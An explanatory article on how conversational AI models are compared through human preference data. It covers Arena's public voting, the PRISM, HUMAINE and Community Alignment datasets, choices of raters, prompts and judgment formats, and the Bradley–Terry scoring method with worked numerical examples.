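# Evaluating conversational AI models with diverse human preference datasets

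## What it means to compare chatbots by people's preferences

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot uses a large language model, a system that learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever a user types. Companies and research groups have released hundreds of these models, and anyone offering one to the public has to choose between them. One way to choose is to ask people which responses they prefer. A person types a message, the *prompt*, and gets a reply, the *response*, from each of two or more models, without knowing which model wrote which. The person then picks the better response or scores each one. Many people do this on many prompts, and the evaluator combines their judgments into a summary, usually a ranked list.

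The best-known list of this kind comes from Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text conversation ranking as of 22 November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place.

### One kind of data, three uses

The records of these votes and ratings are called preference data. Developers use them to train models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer fits a *reward model*, a second program that scores the quality of a response to a prompt, and then adjusts the chatbot until it produces responses with high scores. Evaluators use the same sort of records to rank finished models by preference and to estimate how much people would gain from each one. Estimating the gain is harder, since a model can rank first by a small or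 a large margin.

Comparing chatbots means ranking them and estimating what they are worth to users. Training is a different task, but it affects the comparison because it shapes which data people keep. The first published version of HelpSteer2, a training dataset in which three to five people marked each pair of responses, excluded the pairs with high disagreement. Excluding them makes sense for a developer who wants a clean training signal, but an evaluator needs them to find out how many users would dislike a model. To study these pairs, Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual marks from the dataset's creators.

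A ranking of models can also hold steady while people become less satisfied with them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Arena lets voters answer "both are bad", and in the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of votes with that answer rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Yet during 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People had become harder to please, probably because better models kept appearing, but their view of which old model was better hadn't changed. The ranking alone would have hidden the fall in satisfaction, while someone who saw only the "both are bad" votes might have concluded that the models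 had got worse.

### Why an answer key is not enough

Most tests of language models are benchmarks: fixed lists of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that describes Arena's method, grant that such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but object that the questions are not open-ended, that they may have appeared in a model's training data, and that for many complex tasks nobody can establish a correct answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, illustrate the range from questions an answer key can settle, such as what the capital of France is, to those it cannot, such as whether abortion is wrong.

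Much everyday use falls in between. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, three-quarters of consumer conversations with ChatGPT concern practical guidance, information or writing. Requests for information often have a right answer, so a benchmark can cover them, but there are many good ways to answer someone who wants help with an awkward letter to a landlord, and these differ in length, tone and assumptions about the person asking.

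People's preferences between such answers differ a lot, mostly without anyone making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets built mainly from real requests. Setting aside pairs on which every judge was neutral or had only a slight preference, they found that judges disagreed about the better response in 39% of all pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these disagreements by hand to find the causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. For example, when one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. A reader who wants the considerations set out and a reader who wants a quick opinion can both be right about which response is better for them. Errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24% of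 the sampled disagreements. In those cases, one judge may have caught a mistake that another missed, and an answer key would be a better way to judge the responses.

People disagree more deeply about religion and morals than about the length of a reply. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out that if a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found wide variation on this and similar matters within every country, so making one version of a chatbot per country would not solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues tested whether people seem to disagree only because they ask about different things. They looked at groups of prompts with the same meaning, such as one around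 the question "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and found that people's preferences still differed.

### Five users and three models

Suppose five people ask models A, B and C whether to take a job in another city. Model A briskly recommends a course of action. Model B sets out the considerations and asks a question in return. Model C writes at length about duty to one's family. Each person then gives each model a *rating*, a score from 0 to 100.

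| User | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 80 | 75 | 30 |
| Tom | 75 | 70 | 20 |
| Priya | 90 | 80 | 35 |
| Joan | 30 | 85 | 20 |
| Samuel | 15 | 65 | 75 |
| Average | 58 | 75 | 36 |

Suppose the evaluator had asked only for votes. A *pairwise vote* is one person's choice between two responses, sometimes with a tie allowed. Maria, Tom and Priya would vote for A over B, and Joan and Samuel for B over A, so A wins three to two. A and B each beat C four to one. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, against one opponent or averaged over several. A's average win rate is (60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%, B's is (40% + 80%) / 2 = 60%, and C's is 20%. A also has the most first choices, three out of five, so it leads on all of these measures.

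B nevertheless has the highest average rating, at 75 (375 / 5) compared with 58 (290 / 5) for A. The three people who prefer A rate it 5, 5 and 10 points above B, while Joan rates B 55 points above A and Samuel rates it 50 points above. A vote gives Maria's mild preference the same weight as Joan's strong one.

The evaluator cannot fix this by counting the votes differently, because the same votes can come from different ratings. If Maria, Tom and Priya had each rated B 40 points lower, at 35, 30 and 40, they would still rank A first, B second and C third, so every vote would stay the same. But B's average would drop to 51, and A would now lead on ratings too. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that a voting rule in the classic setting "observes no signal about preference intensity". Repeated votes can recover some of this missing information, because people choose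 less consistently between options they value almost equally, but only under further assumptions about how people choose.

Evaluators want to measure *utility*, a number for how much a person benefits from a model or values using it. Ratings measure it only roughly. Samuel's 75 may express more enthusiasm than Maria's 80 if Samuel tends to give lower scores. Kirk and colleagues, who had participants rate responses with a slider, chose ratings partly because an analyst can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They also acknowledge that ratings are noisier and harder to compare between people.

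*Welfare* is a summary of utility over a whole population. If uᵢ(m) is the utility of user i from model m, then average welfare among n users is

W(m) = [u₁(m) + u₂(m) + … + uₙ(m)] / n.

If we treat the ratings in the table as utilities, W(B) = 75. An evaluator who worried most about the worst-served user would instead compare the lowest ratings, 15 for A, 65 for B and 20 for C, and would also pick B. Kirk and colleagues compute two welfare measures, the average rating and the likelihood that a user rates the model highest. Among the five users here, B has the highest average rating, but A is the most likely to be rated highest, at 60%. Real populations can be more divided. In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, the most-chosen model was the favourite only 45% of the time, even though each participant saw at most four models at once.

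*Heterogeneity* means real differences between people or tasks in which model is preferred, as opposed to random noise. Samuel is the only one of the five who likes C best. This is heterogeneity if he would say so again next week and other people like him would too, but noise if he moved the slider by mistake. A table with one row per person can't distinguish the two. Data from many more people can reveal patterns. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found that one model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

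An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, winner, set or mix of models. Two such rules, "most first choices wins" and "highest average rating wins", pick different winners for these five users. More data would not remove this disagreement, because the rules take different information into account. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, is much older than chatbots. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies it to ranking language models, on the grounds that people use them for different goals and that a large group of like-minded users should be fairly represented in the result.

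### From paid raters to public votes

Researchers asked people to judge chatbots well before the current models existed. The alternative was an automatic score that compared the chatbot's reply with a reference reply. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of these scores agreed poorly with human judgement, because a conversation allows many good replies and the test set typically holds one. So researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to chat with a chatbot and judge it.

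Smith and colleagues compared five methods of collecting crowdworkers' judgements of chatbots. The methods varied in whether workers rated one model or chose between two, and in whether they judged each reply or the whole conversation. No method was best in every case. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation better. Comparing whole conversations was better at catching faults that took several turns to emerge, and rating one model at a time worked well for similar models that differed slightly in quality. The conversations were rather artificial, since workers played an assigned character and always opened with "Hi!". Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that crowdworkers are not necessarily the people a system is meant for.

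Arena replaced paid workers with volunteers who brought their own questions. LMSYS opened the site in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces LMSYS to a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. The launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from about a week, with the group's own model, Vicuna, in first place. The group used pairwise votes because, as Chiang and colleagues later explained, it is difficult to get a large crowd to grade answers by the same standard. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. It is now a business, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations.

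Arena's public log identifies voters only by a scrambled network address, so analysts cannot tell whether older or religious people vote differently. Several groups have since built datasets that record who is voting. PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected at Meta, has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, and HUMAINE, by Petrova and colleagues, has 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. None of these datasets represents the world's population. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries, and Kirk and colleagues say that their participants skew white, Western and educated.

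### What an evaluator has to decide

The evaluator must first decide whose preferences count and what those people should talk to the models about. If the five users had not included Joan and Samuel, for example, A would have won on ratings as well as on votes. The evaluator must also decide whether to collect votes, ratings or both, because votes don't record how strong a preference is and nobody can add that information afterwards.

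Arena's 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, far too many for each voter to compare, so evaluators usually turn the scattered votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model one score and derives win probabilities from the differences between scores. The evaluator then has to test whether groups of users disagree by more than chance would produce, and estimate how much each group values each model. These steps should come before choosing an aggregation rule and asking whether one model can serve everybody or some users would be better off with a different one.

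Before acting on the result, the evaluator should check that the ranking would hold with a different sample of voters or a few dishonest ones, and should test separately for things voters are bad at judging, such as factual errors. Cost also matters when choosing a model to deploy. In November 2026, Arena placed Gemini 4 Carbon 46 points above MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but Gemini's median cost was about five cents per task, compared with one cent for MiMo. To decide whether Gemini is worth the extra four cents, a buyer needs to estimate how much more users would gain from it.

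## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask them

Anyone who collects preference data has to choose whom to recruit, how to have them talk to chatbots, which responses to show them and how to record their judgments. Each choice can change which model ranks highest, and researchers have made these choices in very different ways.

### Four datasets

Arena lets anyone who visits its site vote. According to its *How It Works*, visitors learn the names of the two models only after they vote. The site had about 53,000 votes from 19,000 network addresses at the time of its first data release (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Outside researchers work with much smaller extracts. Arena, then called LMArena,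 released about 140,000 votes from its text conversations (LMArena, 2025). At the time, it was receiving prompts in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English. In April 2026 Arena also published the full history of its rankings, but not the votes behind them.

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. Each person filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. The researchers then asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software turned into a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number.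 The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone, offering two responses at each turn. The researchers told all the models to stay within 50 words, so that participants wouldn't reward length or tire so quickly. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

Petrova and colleagues recruited HUMAINE's 23,404 participants through Prolific, where they work. The participants filled 22 *strata*, groups with their own recruitment targets: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each of Britain and the United States, plus five political affiliations in Britain and three in the United States. Participants chose their own topic, and the software sent each message they typed to the same two anonymous models, drawn from 28. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or called a tie on five questions: reasoning, communication style, the flow of the conversation,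 trust and safety, and the overall winner. This produced 119,890 judgments, or about 24,000 comparisons. An algorithm chose pairs of models whose contest was hard to predict, because a predictable result adds little to a ranking.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues at Meta hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. Two to four times in each conversation, a participant chose the best of four responses. Of the 233,319 comparisons, 66% are not in English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Some opening prompts came from a fixed list, and participants wrote the rest. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset is meant for finding out what kinds of response people prefer. Researchers cannot use it to rank models, because Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote every response.

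| | PRISM | HUMAINE | Community Alignment | Arena's 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 23,404 in Britain and the US | 3,603 in five countries | Unknown |
| Models | 21 | 28 | 1 | 53 |
| Size | 8,011 conversations | 119,890 judgments | 233,319 comparisons | About 140,000 votes |
| Prompts | Participants' own, some on set themes | Participants' own | Fixed list and participants' own | Visitors' own |
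| Turns | Two or more, 3.4 on average | Three or more, median six | Two to four | Any number |
| Judgment | Hidden slider, 1 to 100 | Better model or tie, on five questions | Best of four | Better model, tie or both bad |
| Raters per prompt | One | One | Ten or more for 2,582 prompts | Almost always one |
| Facts about the rater | Detailed survey | Country, age, ethnicity, politics | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics | None |

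### Visitors or recruits

Arena's visitors are unpaid and bring questions they want answered, while recruited participants have to be paid. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £16,000 in total. HUMAINE's earned the same rate for about a quarter of an hour per comparison, or some £54,000 in total. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. When LMSYS released its first votes, it cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2 alone, and noted that this data wasn't available to others.

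The money buys control over who takes part. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are under 50, and 70% of them prefer model A to model B, while only 30% of the older users do. Among all users A's win rate is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%.

Now suppose that 90% of the visitors to a voting site are under 50. The site will report

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%.

More votes reduce random error but not the error from an unrepresentative group of voters. With a million votes, the margin of error around that 66% would be a tenth of a percentage point, but the figure would still be 12 points too high. A thousand people recruited in the right proportions would give the correct figure, with a margin of error of about three points.

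Recruits are not a random sample of the public either, because only people who have signed up for paid online work can be recruited. Kirk and colleagues sought 300 people each from Britain and the United States who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but some skew remained. Outside those two countries, Prolific's workers live mainly in Europe and North America. To stop the countries with the most workers from dominating, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies with quotas. These averaged under 30 people per country, which is far too few to describe views in any one country, though together they bring in views from many.

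Paid participants also have a reason to hurry. While training annotators, Zhang and colleagues included test questions in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt, and dismissed people who failed two or more. In all, they removed over 350 annotators for failing various quality checks. HUMAINE used a language model to detect one-word messages and repeated text, and removed anyone who received three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of participants.

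A large set of judgments can also come from a small number of people. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers in 2022, has 169,352 comparisons. According to Zhang and colleagues, these came from 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons.

### Free or fixed prompts

When people write their own prompts, the evaluator learns how models handle requests that somebody actually made. But what people ask depends on the instructions. PRISM's participants tended to bring up recipes, travel and popular culture when they could talk about anything. When Kirk and colleagues asked for controversial topics, participants turned to abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The models' ranking also changed, with Zephyr 7B, a small open model, doing well in the controversial conversations but not in the unrestricted ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 doing the reverse.

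Kirk and colleagues also applied their scoring method to Arena's votes, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena. They suggest several explanations: Arena had more coding and practical tasks, PRISM had a more varied sample, and PRISM's participants were paid. The 50-word limit may also have mattered, because it removes any advantage of a long, thorough answer. The two datasets differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

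Even when participants can discuss whatever they like, the mix of conversations is uneven. A language model that sorted HUMAINE's conversations classed 71.5% as requests for information and only 2.4% as technical help. Someone choosing a coding assistant would learn little from these conversations, however carefully Petrova and colleagues picked the participants.

A fixed list of prompts lets many people judge the same responses, but whoever writes the list decides what the data covers. Zhang and colleagues had Llama draft 1,146 prompts and told it to avoid health, politics, misinformation and several other sensitive subjects. But health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations. Community Alignment's participants also wrote prompts of their own, which may fill some of this gap, but usually only one person rated the responses to each. People may also judge an answer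 to a stranger's question differently from an answer to their own, a possibility Zhang and colleagues raise about their survey.

Datasets also differ in how users talk. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined users' claims in conversations from Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF. Arena had more examples with invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and the largest share of the three of users whom the study's automatic grader marked as low in openness. A model that readily agrees with users might therefore do better in one dataset than in another, even if both groups of users had the same tastes.

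### Responses that are too alike

In the earlier example of five users, Samuel rated model A at 15, model B at 65 and model C at 75. If he had seen only A and B, he would have voted for B, and nobody would have found out that he preferred C.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary preference datasets have this problem on a large scale. They surveyed 15,000 people, showing each one 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, with four responses to each prompt. They had chosen three of the four responses to express different values, and most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions that sociologists use to compare societies. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and having a say.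 Most people's choices averaged out near the middle of both dimensions, but in every country a substantial number fell towards each of the four corners.

The researchers then gave 21 models the same prompts and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational, self-expressive answers. These answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

A dataset built from such answers will miss most of the variation in what people want. The usual way to get four candidate responses is to draw them independently, by putting the prompt to one or more models with some randomness switched on. If each draw has probability *p* of giving a traditional response, the chance of at least one among four is

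1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 15% of sets of four responses contained a traditional one, averaged across the models. If the chance *p* that a single response is traditional were the same for every prompt and model, it would be about 4%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. A researcher would then have to show people 23 responses to every prompt for 60% of the sets to contain a traditional one. Making the responses more random did not reliably help, because their wording can vary more without their values doing so.

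To fix this, they generate the four responses together, so that one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, and it needs only a short instruction asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. When GPT-4o responded to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, every response began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

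To test whether this affects what a developer can learn, Zhang and colleagues trained models on PRISM's prompts to favour each of the four values in turn. A language model replaced the human raters and chose the response that best fitted the value. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the versions without fine-tuning only slightly more often than chance. With responses that a single model had written together, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. So adding more models to the pool is a poor substitute for asking one model to vary its answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed this only for these two dimensions, and people may differ in many other ways.

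How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer deciding how a future model should behave needs to show people responses that no current model would give by default. An evaluator choosing between existing models needs their ordinary responses. If those are all alike, a narrow margin between the models is correct, because switching from one to another would make little difference. But the narrow margin is not evidence that the users all want the same thing.

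### One turn or several

Judging a single response is quick, but some differences between models take several turns to appear. Smith and colleagues found that workers could barely tell the chatbots apart in the first turn or two, which were mostly greetings, and that the stronger model's advantage appeared later. In a longer conversation, however, the two models' responses diverge, and the researcher has to decide how the conversation continues.

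Petrova and colleagues sent every message to both models because separate conversations would soon become impossible to compare. If one answer were brief and the other a long tutorial, for example, the user would ask different follow-up questions. The drawback is that the same message has to fit both conversations. If only one reply includes a question about which city the user lives in, the user's next message will suit one conversation better than the other.

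Kirk and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the winning model after the opening turn. The conversation then runs naturally, but the participant is comparing two responses from the same model. Evaluators can therefore use PRISM to compare different models only on people's first impressions.

After each vote, Arena draws a new pair of models, and both continue the conversation from the winning response. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model continues from the response on its own side of the screen. About 30% of votes come after the first in a session, and one session had 118 votes. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models scored lower when it counted these later votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash fell less when the previous response came from another Gemini model, so a later vote partly measures how well a model continues a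 conversation that a different model began.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) points out that a record in the Arena release is one judgment from what may be a longer session, not an independent conversation. An analyst who treated the 140,000 votes as the opinions of 140,000 people would be too confident in the result.

### Votes or ratings

Ratings capture how strongly people feel, which votes leave out, but they are noisy. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of a single chatbot depended heavily on the day they collected them, probably because a different mix of workers was online. To make the ratings comparable, they had to collect them for all their chatbots at the same time. Votes are less vulnerable to this problem because the same person judges both models on one occasion.

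Their 2022 study is still a useful comparison of the two approaches. They took BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot from Facebook, and compared it with three others: a version that could give shorter replies, a much smaller version, and a model of the same size with no training on dialogue. They expected BlenderBot 3B to win each time, so the higher its win rate, the better the method was at detecting the difference. These are the results when workers judged which chatbot they preferred:

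| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between conversations each chatbot had with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate one chatbot's replies turn by turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

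No method was best throughout. Choosing at every turn, for example, gave the clearest result in the last column but did not separate the large model from the small one at all.

The column on shorter replies matters most for later work. Workers clearly favoured the longer replies when they saw both side by side, but only slightly when they rated one chatbot at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that the side-by-side view made the difference in length easier to notice. Chatbot users normally see only one reply, so a pairwise vote may give weight to differences they would hardly notice in everyday use.

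Votes also take more work than ratings when there are many models. Smith and colleagues needed about six hours of labour to compare one pair of chatbots on one question, and about four and a half hours to rate one chatbot on all three of their questions. At those rates, comparing all 378 pairs of HUMAINE's 28 models on one question would take over 2,000 hours, while rating the 28 models individually on all three questions would take about 120.

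The question also affects how often participants pick a winner. HUMAINE's participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when they judged the models overall, but in 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues think the models may behave equally safely, or that an ordinary chat seldom gives people reason to judge safety. An extra question takes a participant only a few seconds, but it is of little use if the conversation never touched on the subject.

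### One rater or many, and what to record about them

Suppose Maria asks about tax and votes for model A, while Tom asks for a poem and votes for model B. They may have different tastes, or A may be better at tax and B at poetry. Most preference data can't distinguish between these explanations, because each prompt has only one rater. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which catalogues 128,287 comparisons from the Arena release, notes that prompts almost never recur across different pairs of models.

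If ten people judge the same responses to the same prompt, any disagreement must come from the people. Ten raters can show that a prompt divides people, but they can't distinguish an even split from one of 65 to 35. When opinion is evenly divided, the standard error of the share who prefer one response is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. Using ten raters per prompt also means that 10,000 judgments cover only 1,000 prompts, instead of the 10,000 they would cover with one rater each.

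An evaluator can also ask each person for more judgments, to learn whether that person's preferences are consistent. The median participant made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. HUMAINE has barely more than one comparison per participant, so an evaluator can use it to study groups but can learn almost nothing from it about individuals.

Studying groups requires some record of who the raters are. With one, the voting site in the example above could correct its mistake. It would calculate A's win rate separately for younger visitors (70%) and older ones (30%), weight each rate by that group's share of the chatbot's users (60% and 40%), and get 54%. This is *post-stratification*, and Petrova and colleagues do it with census figures. It works only if the older people who took part have the same preferences as the older people who didn't, which is doubtful if only the most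 confident computer users took part. It also can't correct for anything nobody recorded. HUMAINE's groups do not cover gender, education or income.

Asking for personal details takes time and puts privacy at risk, particularly when the conversations are about religion or abortion. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched the conversations for identifying details and forbade users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but they say some risk remains. Arena avoids most of this by not asking, but this means nobody can reweight its votes to match a population.

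### Who is still missing

PRISM's participants skew white and Western, and all of them speak English. Its models are also out of date. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised models, describes all 21 as frontier models of 2023. HUMAINE's participants all come from Britain or the United States, and none of them used images or speech.

Community Alignment shows how hard it is to recruit a representative sample, even with money and a plan. Zhang and colleagues tried to match the population of AI users in each country by age, gender, ethnicity and education. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. They made up 12% of the American participants, 8% of the French and 4% of the Indian. In India, 69% of participants were men. A second round of recruitment and a balanced subset of 2,215 people largely fixed the imbalances in age, gender and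 ethnicity, but not in education. Only about 9% of the Americans in that subset had stopped at secondary school or earlier. Most of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but participants had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English, so the Hindi and Portuguese data leave out people who speak only those languages.

Nobody outside the company can draw up such a list for Arena. Its voters are people who have heard of the site and enjoy comparing chatbots or want free access to them.

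*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) includes people whom these datasets leave out. It gathered 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export their ChatGPT histories. The conversations contain no comparisons between models, but an evaluator could take more realistic prompts from them. The participants came from a website for small online jobs, and many were college students, so this sample too is far from the general population. Users had a mean of 162 conversations but a median of only 60, so prompts drawn at random from the whole pool would come mostly from heavy users.

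All of these projects recruited their participants online, and most recruited people who already do paid online tasks. That may be good enough for a company with similar customers. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients in their eighties would find little relevant data beyond a few thousand comparisons by people over 55 in HUMAINE, and would do better to ask some of its own patients.

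## Turning votes into scores

Arena has never compared many of the 90,951 possible pairs of models, because it retired one model before adding the other. A table of raw win rates would therefore have large gaps, and it would overrate any model that had mostly been compared with weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with both problems by giving each AI model a single score. Arena explains in its *FAQ* that it chose this method because it has a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to compute and is easy to extend.

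### One score per model

Start by giving each AI model a positive number, its strength *s*. The probability that a voter prefers model X to model Y is X's share of their combined strength:

P(X beats Y) = s(X) / [s(X) + s(Y)].

If X has strength 4 and Y has strength 2, X wins 4/6 of the time, or odds of two to one. Dividing the top and bottom by s(X) turns the right-hand side into 1 / [1 + s(Y)/s(X)]. Now define the score θ as the natural logarithm of the strength. The ratio s(Y)/s(X) is then exp(−[θ(X) − θ(Y)]), so

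P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ(X) − θ(Y)])).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model one unit ahead wins 73% of the time. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change any prediction, so the zero point is set by convention.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that were never compared directly, by multiplying the odds. If X beats Y by two to one and Y beats Z by two to one, X should beat Z by four to one, or 80% of the time, though real votes may not follow this rule.

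### From votes to scores

Suppose voters have compared three models, with 90 votes on each pair and no ties.

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 56–34 | 60–30 |
| Y against Z | 56–34 | 60–30 |
| X against Z | 76–14 | 72–18 |

For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the *likelihood*, the probability of getting exactly these votes if the scores were correct. The fitted scores are the ones that make the likelihood as large as possible. In practice, analysts maximise its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

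log-likelihood = sum over all votes of ln P(winner beats loser).

Raising X's score by a small amount changes this sum in proportion to X's actual wins minus its predicted wins, so at the maximum every model's actual and predicted wins must be equal. X won 56 + 76 = 132 votes, Y won 34 + 56 = 90 and Z won 14 + 34 = 48. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all three totals. For example, X's predicted wins are 90 × 4/6 + 90 × 4/5 = 60 + 72 = 132. These strengths don't reproduce each pair's result exactly, because three results have to fit on one scale.

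To find these strengths by hand, set them all to 1 and then repeatedly replace each one with

total wins / sum over opponents of [votes against that opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength)].

In the first round X gets 132 / (90/2 + 90/2) = 1.47, Y gets 1 and Z gets 0.53, a ratio of 2.75 to 1.88 to 1. The second round gives 3.50 to 2.04 to 1, and further rounds approach 4 to 2 to 1. Scoring real vote logs takes a computer, and Arena has published its program, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. A model that won every vote would have no finite score, because a higher score would always fit the votes better.

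Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, and news reports still call its scores "ELO". Elo uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry but updates two chatbots' scores after each vote, by a fixed step times the difference between the result and the prediction, so the same votes in a different order can produce different scores. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) shows that these running scores never settle on the true ones, while scores fitted to all the votes at once do, provided that true scores exist. Elo suits chess players because their skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a chatbot stays the same. Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023.

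Analysts can also add terms to the score difference. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count the votes from them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias so that neither affects the scores. Even a bias that added only 0.1 to the score difference would make the model on the left win 52.5% of the time against an equal model. Extra terms can also correct for a response's style or allow for differences between groups of voters.

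### Reading the point scale

Arena reports scores on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The conversion is

points = 400 × θ / ln 10 + a constant, or about 174 × θ + a constant,

and the win probability becomes

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−[points of X − points of Y] / 400)).

In the example, each doubling of strength is worth 120 points. If Y's score is 1,000, then X has 1,120 and Z has 880.

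The gaps at the top of Arena's text ranking are much smaller. The table shows the scores for 16–22 November 2026, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. The last column applies the formula to the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and each other model.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Gemini 4 Carbon's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
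| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,315 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
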